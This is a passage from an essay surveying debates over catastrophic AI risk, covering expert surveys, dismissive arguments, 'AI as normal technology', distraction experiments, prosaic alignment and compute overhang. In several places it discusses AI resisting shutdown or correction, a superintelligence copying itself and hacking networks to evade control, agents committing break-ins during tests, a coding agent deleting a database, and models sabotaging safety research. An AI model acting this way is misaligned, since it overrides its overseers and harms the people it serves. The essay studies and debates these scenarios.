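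Gradualists accept that AI may become extremely powerful and rely on alignment, oversight or, in many cases, both. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Gradualists fit poorly into Häggström's trichotomy. His second route requires alignment to be much easier than expected, but a gradualist may consider it very hard and still expect steady work to succeed. A gradualist who expects some systems to be misaligned and plans to catch them fits none of his three routes.

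The cultural plateau story requires a ban lasting thousands of years, so supporting a pause doesn't by itself place someone in that category. A pause of six months, the minimum that the 2023 open letter asked for, can't save humanity by itself, but it can give researchers time and so improve the odds of alignment and oversight. In the formula, it would mostly affect the last two probabilities, which gradualists are also trying to improve. Häggström's third route is closer to many pause proposals because it includes a moratorium that ends once developers can guarantee safety.

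What people recommend can also differ from what they expect to happen. Someone may campaign for a ban while expecting governments to refuse, or expect a technical plateau and still support a ban as a precaution. The ethics critic from the hard cases above wants a halt but may reject both premises.

### What surveyed experts believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which beliefs lie behind experts' views of the danger. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but they also included about 100 doctoral students and some 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

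Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. In the cluster that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", respondents tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. In the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", they tended to agree that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

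People who hold the tool view therefore often have two answers to the second premise: AI will not want to harm anyone, and if it misbehaves, someone can turn it off. Both answers may depend on the same picture of what AI is, so both could fail at once if AI turns out to resist being switched off. Counting them as independent protections would then make a believer in the tool view far too confident.

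The clusters are tendencies, and few people may fit either perfectly. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a division into believers and sceptics doesn't account for people who hold both.

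Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at -0.23. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI that is more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

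Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlations could equally arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field's own experiment gives the unfamiliarity theory little support. Respondents read a short passage and rated the statements again. Most of the passages warned about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. However, this is a weak test, because a few minutes' reading can't show what prolonged study would do.

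About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. A self-selected sample like this can show that experts with particular combinations of beliefs exist, and suggest which beliefs go together, but it can't establish what share of all AI experts hold a view. The correlations could also be skewed. If sceptics who know the safety literature well are tired of the subject and ignore such surveys, those who do respond will make sceptics look less informed than they are. Safety researchers, though only about 9 per cent of the sample, may also account for part of the link between knowledge and concern.

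### Disagreements that camps hide

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts on AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

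When each expert chose three main concerns, only 26.8 per cent of the panel chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. The centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 per cent.

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each risk by 2030, assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. The average was 12 per cent for environmental harm and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, compared with 9 per cent for misaligned AI. These figures fit poorly with the usual division between people who worry about social harms and people who worry about catastrophe. But a harm could count as a "catastrophe" while falling far short of extinction, for example by causing more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

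Most experts expected substantial harm, but their sharpest disagreements about severity were over the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment. Their written reasons also differed. One participant thought any harm would come from human values in the model, since AI has no goals of its own. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing its tasks is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whatever its inner nature. A third expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller harms, rather than one superintelligence causing a disaster. All three were discussing the same risk but imagined it differently, which a single probability from each would not have shown.

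Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel may be more worried than experts in general. Some participants nominated themselves, all were specialists in AI risk, and each rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. As with Field's survey, the range of opinions is more informative than the averages.

The panel's experts also disagreed about questions other than what will happen, such as how much responsibility companies that supply computing power and data should bear when other people's AI systems cause harm. Saeri and colleagues regard this as largely a dispute about values, which more data would not settle. Two people could assign the same probability to every survival story and still disagree about who should pay to bring one about.

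## Dismissal and its arguments

People who dismiss catastrophic danger from AI make four separate claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing:

- Current methods will not produce AI capable enough to be dangerous.
- More capable AI would be harmless, or people would correct it in time.
- Nobody can specify the risk well enough to act on it.
- AI's present harms deserve the attention instead.

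Critics often combine these claims, but someone can put present harms first and still believe that AI may one day destroy humanity.

### Current methods will stall

The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, who calls language models an off-ramp on the road to AI. The argument has three premises. The first is that a catastrophe would require AI that understands the world and plans in it at least as well as people do. The second is that language models can't reach that level, however much developers improve them, and the third is that no other method is close to reaching it. The conclusion is that the danger is too distant to plan for.

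In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the models of the day were easily fooled, invented falsehoods and sometimes failed at reasoning about causes. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 undermine the first premise, because the agents did something dangerous regardless of how well they understand the world. LeCun may still be right that language models will never match human understanding.

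A list of a model's mistakes is also weak evidence of what it can't do, because models' capabilities are so uneven. And "current methods" rely more on post-training than they did in 2023, so a correct prediction about the limits of learning from text might not apply to the systems companies now build.

The remaining, narrower claim is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a long way off. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) answers people who would therefore wait by pointing out that learning how to make such a system safe may take even longer than building it.

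### Harmless, or corrected in time

Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her remark and sets out the opposing argument that people find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. On this argument, a system with a badly specified goal would also have reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve that goal if someone gave it a different one.

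Richards and his co-authors, three AI researchers at Montreal universities and a vice-president of Google, don't rely on AI being benevolent. They think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely, for these reasons:

1. When one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment.
2. AI can't do any of these by itself. People supply its energy and chips, control the weapons and decide how many data centres to build.
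3. This would change only if people automated the whole economy, from mining to chip-making, or gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction.
4. People could intervene at each step along the way.

Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people the way people need plants for oxygen. But people clear forests even though they need plants. An AI that needed power stations would need only enough people to run them, and only until machines could do the work.

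The biological argument does rebut the crude claim that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. The essay cites the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants is thought to have contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example is less comforting than it looks, though, because the plants would have contributed to this loss without any intent to harm.

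Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to avoid a shutdown. This reply is partly true by definition, since a system that outperforms people at almost everything will outperform them at getting past checkpoints. It doesn't show that developers would reach that point without warning.

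The checkpoints before superintelligence are therefore more important. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prevent it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

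Pinker's advice is also an odd reason for doing nothing. It describes what the survival stories call a cultural plateau, which requires somebody to impose and enforce a ban. Anyone who feels safe because humanity would refuse to build the machine is relying on the kind of decision that supporters of a pause are asking governments to make.

### Too vague to act on

Richards and colleagues compare some warnings about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other problem, and evidence about how likely it is makes no difference. This is a good objection to anyone who reasons that way. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for example, put the risk at 5 per cent or more, and a risk that large would deserve attention even if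 the loss were finite.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs and benefits of any policy are just as uncertain. They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this argument, estimates of P(doom) can't justify restricting who may develop AI.

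The weakness of the numbers affects both sides. If there is no basis for saying 50 per cent, there is none for the Noema essay's "extremely unlikely" either, and a government that leaves AI unrestricted is also acting without knowing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by recommending measures that would be useful whichever side is right, such as transparency and research to reduce uncertainty. But they also say that some measures against superintelligence would make ordinary risks worse, and vice versa. Limiting access to powerful models might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market in a few companies. Choosing between limiting and widening access therefore requires at least a rough view of which danger is greater.

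"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Astronomers took those measurements because a 2 per cent chance was worth worrying about. By this analogy, a speculative risk should be investigated urgently, though nobody yet has an equivalent of the telescope for AI.

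Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, borrows a parody about size, in which nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The parody answers the complaint about measurement but not Narayanan and Kapoor's more important point, that what matters is power and that people can deny power to a very capable system.

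### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are a boundary case. They reject policies designed around catastrophe, but they also reject the label "AI skeptics" and expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades.

They argue that inventions take time to spread. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had looked accurate partly because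 one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

This argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should decide whether they agreed with the argument. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and society can intervene at each stage of deployment.

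They take safety seriously at those stages. They recommend auditing and monitoring AI systems, giving each system only the access it needs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also want better defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters against phishing and screening of materials for biological weapons. They do not oppose regulation in general, and according to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. Of the survival stories, they rely mainly on oversight, which brings them close to the gradualists. Like the dismissers, they refuse to let hypothetical catastrophe decide policy.

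AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users of a technology, not the most cautious, determine how fast it spreads. AI companies can use their own models immediately to speed up research, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. The two sides also disagree about how widely AI is used now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

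The break-ins of July 2026 count against the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the agents did their damage during a test. But the damage was small by Amodei's account, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger security at possible targets. The case shows that development needs safeguards too, but it does not show that their kind of safeguard would be inadequate.

They have made predictions that could count against them. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that people often give to charity willingly, so a chatbot that raised more money than human fundraisers would not refute the second prediction. They also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, which in 2025 they thought researchers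 were nowhere close to achieving.

### Present harms and the distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates extreme risks, quotes their concluding call for serious discussion of "actual risks". The phrase assumes that doomsday is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. The editors also complained that talk of doomsday does practical harm, a separate claim that can be tested against evidence.

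Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct that complaint in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

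They find little support for either premise. Investment rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT itself more simply explains both the money and the worry. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before AI, and tobacco companies did it by playing risks down. Attention isn't always zero-sum, because a warning about extreme risks can make people more interested in AI's other risks. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though this doesn't affect the reasoning.

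Richards and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws, and funders have limited money. Measures against extinction can also conflict with measures against present harms. Restricting the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI systems harder to inspect. Governments would therefore have to choose between these goals even if nobody were distracted. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such trade-offs exist, and give the example of removing bias from training data, which might do nothing about existential risk.

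Some critics say the choice is easy because work on present problems will also solve the extreme ones. According to this argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI becomes an existential danger only through human carelessness, ignorance or malice, and there are already good reasons to reduce those. But it is hard to know which failings matter most, and finding out may require the research on extreme scenarios that the argument is meant to make unnecessary.

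In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 in the United States in the first, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in the second, and 4,800 in the United States in the third. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

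Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact. The third study collected all three ratings.

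The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. "Corrected" means adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant once corrected |
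| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant once corrected | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance once corrected | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the distraction argument, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. That study's results are compatible with a change between a fall of roughly 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Participants in every group also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction summarizes the results more accurately than their title does.

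The experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, while critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

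There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills introduced in American state legislatures that year, dozens of which passed. State governments had evidently not forgotten present harms. But California enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models in 2025, so the veto is no longer a good example. None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Similarly, organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, but they might have received more without that talk.

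If someone proved that warnings of extinction divert money and legislation from present harms, that would be a reason to warn more carefully, but it would not make extinction less likely.

### Explaining the sceptics

Yampolskiy groups people who doubt the danger by their reasons for doubting it. Some are not experts, and others are experts in the wrong subject. He argues that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an authority on its safety, just as knowing about cement doesn't qualify them to decide where emergency exits should go. Some doubters are professional sceptics, who question everything, while others haven't read the literature or have met only weak versions of its arguments. Others have a salary, shares or a reputation that depends on AI, or are misled by biases such as optimism.

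People of all these types surely exist, but being one of them doesn't make a person wrong. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, which has an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. That is a reason not to take his word, but it doesn't answer the argument about checkpoints, which anyone can examine without trusting him. The motives of people who warn about AI can be questioned in the same way. Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn about it, and safety researchers' careers depend on the danger being taken seriously.

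Yampolskiy defines sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community. That consensus partly reflects who joins the community, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of preventing it.

Researchers have tested ignorance more directly than any other explanation for dismissal. Field's brief reading experiment, described earlier, gave it little support, although the passages included one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Ignorance can hardly explain the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who have repeatedly debated the AI Futures Project in public.

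Yampolskiy also lists more than 30 objections to worrying about AI, in six categories, and answers them on their merits. The strength of those answers doesn't depend on how well read sceptics are or whether they have something to gain. His comparison with the tobacco industry illustrates this. The companies' profits explain why they denied that cigarettes were dangerous, but it took medical evidence to show that they were wrong.

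## Gradualist safety and its premises

Gradualists believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and that the best way to reduce the danger is to make AI safer step by step while building it. Unlike people who dismiss the danger, they think it should guide policy, but they would let development continue rather than pause it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens with this position. The company says it exists because it expects AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, thinks the change could begin within a decade, and is not confident that it will go well.

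Gradualists usually justify building a technology they fear with four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. Researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make such models safe.
3. Safety work can advance safety by more than it advances capabilities, which is known as differential progress.
4. Warning signs will come early enough for people to act on them.

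If someone will build AI anyway, a careful developer prevents little by staying out. Taking part gives it access and a chance to prioritize safety, and early warnings should let it stop if the work goes badly.

### Prosaic alignment

Much of the intellectual case comes from Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI as AGI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Prosaic alignment means aligning such a system. People also use the term for alignment work that relies on existing methods, which is not quite the same, since new methods might also help to align prosaic AGI. Ngo, for example, hopes that a deeper theory of intelligence will help to align AI that companies build without one.

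Christiano was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do meaningful alignment work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. If it will look much like today's neural networks, researchers can start with those. The other thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. As Ngo points out, people in either group could conclude that they should build AGI themselves, either to find out what it looks like or to build a kind they understood better. Ngo thinks Christiano was trying to avoid both conclusions.

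Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, defends the approach but doubts that its methods will work on a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. He argues that theoretical alignment is not close to a solution after years of work, whereas AI aligned only by prosaic methods already solves theoretical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Prosaic alignment therefore only has to keep models safe until one of them can solve alignment, and make that model trustworthy enough for people to use its answer after checking it. Checking may be the hardest part, because nobody can check a proposed solution to alignment as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

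Halberstadt also strongly favours a slowdown or pause. Someone can therefore do the research that gradualists recommend without accepting that development should continue.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, gives a more exact version of the plan in a comment on Ngo's essay. He imagines AI arriving in successive generations. Each generation must not take over, and it must be useful enough to help people make the next one meet the same two conditions, so it has to be good at safety research and must not sabotage it. Small risks add up across generations, as they do with oversight in the survival stories. If each of ten generations had a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 per cent.

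### Someone will build it anyway

Science 2.0's *Alignment Through World Understanding* (2026), written after the July break-ins, states this premise in its strongest form. It argues that so much power and market dominance are at stake that "nothing will stop the march forward", and that China would probably carry on even if Europe and the United States agreed on rules.

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the point by asking whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and he conceded that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research. The argument therefore depends on more than someone building advanced AI eventually. The delay also has to be short, or the later developer has to be much less careful.

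The length of the delay depends on how replaceable people are. Some alignment researchers reject the idea that if they refused a job, someone equally able would take it, because few people push the frontier forward and the best candidate is often much better than the next. Ngo adds that the belief in replaceability can be self-fulfilling. He expects that the ChatGPT team justified its launch by thinking that someone else would otherwise do it. But the most likely rivals included researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and justified their work the same way. If they had all refused, the belief that someone else would do it might have been wrong.

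A commenter replied, probably correctly, that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and university researchers would have kept going, but more slowly. Ngo himself thinks that because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone, the journalist Karen Hao goes too far when she writes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build large language models. So other people could probably have built the technology too. Safety-minded researchers probably brought it forward, but nobody knows by how many years.

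Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* objects that talk of inevitability shifts the discussion from whether to build AI to how. The article says that industry insiders who raise the alarm overwhelmingly want AI to seem inevitable and do not want anyone to halt or slow it. That is too sweeping, since the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow down. But the objection identifies a real weakness, because whether anyone stops AI depends partly on what voters and governments choose, and they are less likely to try if everyone tells them it is impossible.

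The premise also supports taking part only if the participant stays careful. Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's "Core views", that the statement never discusses incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a company that claims it will resist should explain how. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later did.

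### Access to the most capable models

Dario Amodei gave an early version of this argument while at OpenAI, in an interview with Hao that Ngo quotes. He said that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems with some of its "opportunities and difficulties" and hoped that learning to handle them would prepare it for AGI. Anthropic's first paper made the related point that researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no general and highly capable AI to study, but that this excuse no longer held once large language models existed.

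The argument is clearly strong, and Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 relied on it. Marks adds a point about method in studying debate, a proposed technique in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. If researchers had never studied plain RLHF, they could not tell whether debate worked because of the arguments or merely because people gave feedback.

Ngo objects that Anthropic was building an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant better behaved. Without a limit, this reasoning can justify building any model, because each generation will have problems that researchers could not study in the one before.

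Researchers also don't have to build models to get access to them. Marks himself thinks that accelerating a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He considers several other options substantially better, including work at the UK's AI Security Institute or at independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Researchers at these organisations do need somebody to build the models they study, but their need for access is a reason to let them examine whatever models exist. To justify making more capable ones, gradualists have to rely on the claim that others would make them anyway.

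Another commenter, Raemon, questions whether earlier access helps, arguing that companies will work on obvious problems once they appear, because such problems embarrass them and put off customers. If safety researchers speed up development, the problems and the danger both arrive sooner, so the researchers gain no extra time to solve those problems and lose years they could have spent on less obvious ones. One reply was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough to make the world pause until it is solved, so work on such problems could still be valuable, though less than it first seems.

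### Advancing safety faster than capabilities

Few gradualists claim that safety work has no effect on capabilities. Geoffrey Irving worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that technical safety work in companies "both improves safety and speeds up" progress in AI. He thinks the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks are correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with. Marks considers the side effect basically inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products more valuable.

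A technique therefore helps safety only if it advances safety research more than it speeds up capabilities. Suppose it gives researchers the equivalent of three months' progress on safety and brings more capable models forward by one month. Safety gains two months. If the technique also makes a product popular enough to attract heavy investment, and the next models arrive six months early as a result, safety loses three months. Critics and defenders of RLHF disagree about which case it resembles.

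### Warning signs

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would have a slow takeoff, meaning that it would become superintelligent gradually. Ngo considers Christiano vindicated over Yudkowsky, who originally predicted a much faster takeoff. If AI improves gradually, people can expect to see small failures before large ones.

The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman relies on this in his debate with Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction," he says, and people will then have an opportunity to stop. Shapira answers that he can't see anyone who could stop all the AI companies. Korman suggests that another company might notice that OpenAI had lost control, and that President Trump would then order drone strikes. This assumes that people could still find the system and bomb it. Korman also says that many things in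 history could have gone badly for humanity and never did, but people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

The July break-ins are good evidence for the premise. They were a very clear warning that arrived before AI could cause a catastrophe, and executives and employees responded by talking publicly about slowing down. But the warning came from agents whose behaviour people could discover. In his exchange with Marks, Ngo argues that developers have no solid signal of how close they are to a takeover, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. He compares developers to the British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and stayed in control only because the Indians were divided. Copies of a single model, trained to have the same personality, might unite much more easily.

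Halberstadt gives another reason for doubt. He expects that companies unable to align their models properly would resort to superficial tricks rather than slow down, and that these tricks would appear to work but later fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. He offers this as a reason to do prosaic alignment well, but such tricks would also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. The premise is most convincing for accidents involving systems too weak to hide what they are doing.

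### The compute overhang argument

Some gradualists go further and argue that faster progress now can make AI safer by reducing overhang, the stock of unused resources available to developers. For example, if chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, developers can use all the extra computing power at once when they start again, and AI's capabilities may jump.

Suppose the computing power available for a single model doubles every year and models become dangerous at 10 units. The table shows the largest model developers train each year.

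| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Pause in years 1 to 3, chip supply unaffected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Pause in years 1 to 3, supply doubles every two years until year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Without a pause, developers cross the danger line in year 4, after studying a model half as large as the one that crosses it. If they pause and chip production continues as before, they still cross the line in year 4, but the largest model they have studied is only a sixteenth as large because they skipped the intermediate models. In the last row, the pause also reduces demand for chips, so developers cross the line two years later and study a model half as large first.

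Christiano applies the idea to money and ideas as well as chips. In passages that Ngo quotes, he writes that low investment in AI agents creates "dry tinder". Once the incentives rise, investment will surge and developers will quickly find all the easy improvements, so investing earlier should slow progress later. He similarly defends RLHF by arguing that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He would also prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to increase spending. If they could spend at most $100 billion on a model, for example, they could increase spending only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

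Ngo objects that people can use this reasoning to defend speeding up whatever they like. They choose an input, such as algorithms, investment or public understanding, and assume that something else will limit progress later. But if safety advocates find reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to limit progress. The simplest expectation is that earlier work lets people do more later. Ngo thinks this applies especially to Christiano, who argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would build up continuously. If it did, early gains would compound.

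Hardware was the best candidate for a fixed limit. But Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that chip supply responds to demand, as in the last row of the table. He also recalls Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made any overhang larger.

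A narrower form of Christiano's defence survives. He admits that progress depends partly on the passage of time, and claims only that particular resources would otherwise pile up unused. That can happen, and the middle row of the table shows why it would matter. But anyone who uses the argument has to say which input will hold progress back later, and why that input won't grow faster in response. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's other work, says the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

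### Cooperating with AI companies

People who fear AI also have to decide whether to work with the companies that build it. In the same 2022 essay, Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked this way, with two of its biggest teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers.

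Alexander still saw little reason to turn against the companies. He argued that a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to those that could be shamed, helping less careful rivals catch up. The companies paid for good safety research and gave the researchers access to their latest models. They might also agree to common rules, help draft regulation, or slow down as they approached superintelligence, as DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had suggested he might. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a campaign against the companies could make them as hostile to its advocates as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists.

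These reasons are sensible as long as the companies in the lead are the more careful ones. Ngo thinks cooperation also taught people to keep quiet. He admits he once downvoted a post on the subject, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also understands that Christiano opposed the company's strategy of scaling its language models, but could find no public criticism of it from Christiano's time there. Outsiders who respected Christiano could therefore take his presence as an endorsement of plans he disliked.

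Refusing to take part has drawbacks too. In another comment, Jan Kulveit writes that in early 2023 his research group in Prague thought of several ways to make language models more capable, and deliberately neither published nor pursued them. He says that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Researchers may join a company hoping for more influence, but Marks considers this a weak reason to join at present. He has found Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, but he expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI does more of the research.

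### How a safety framework works

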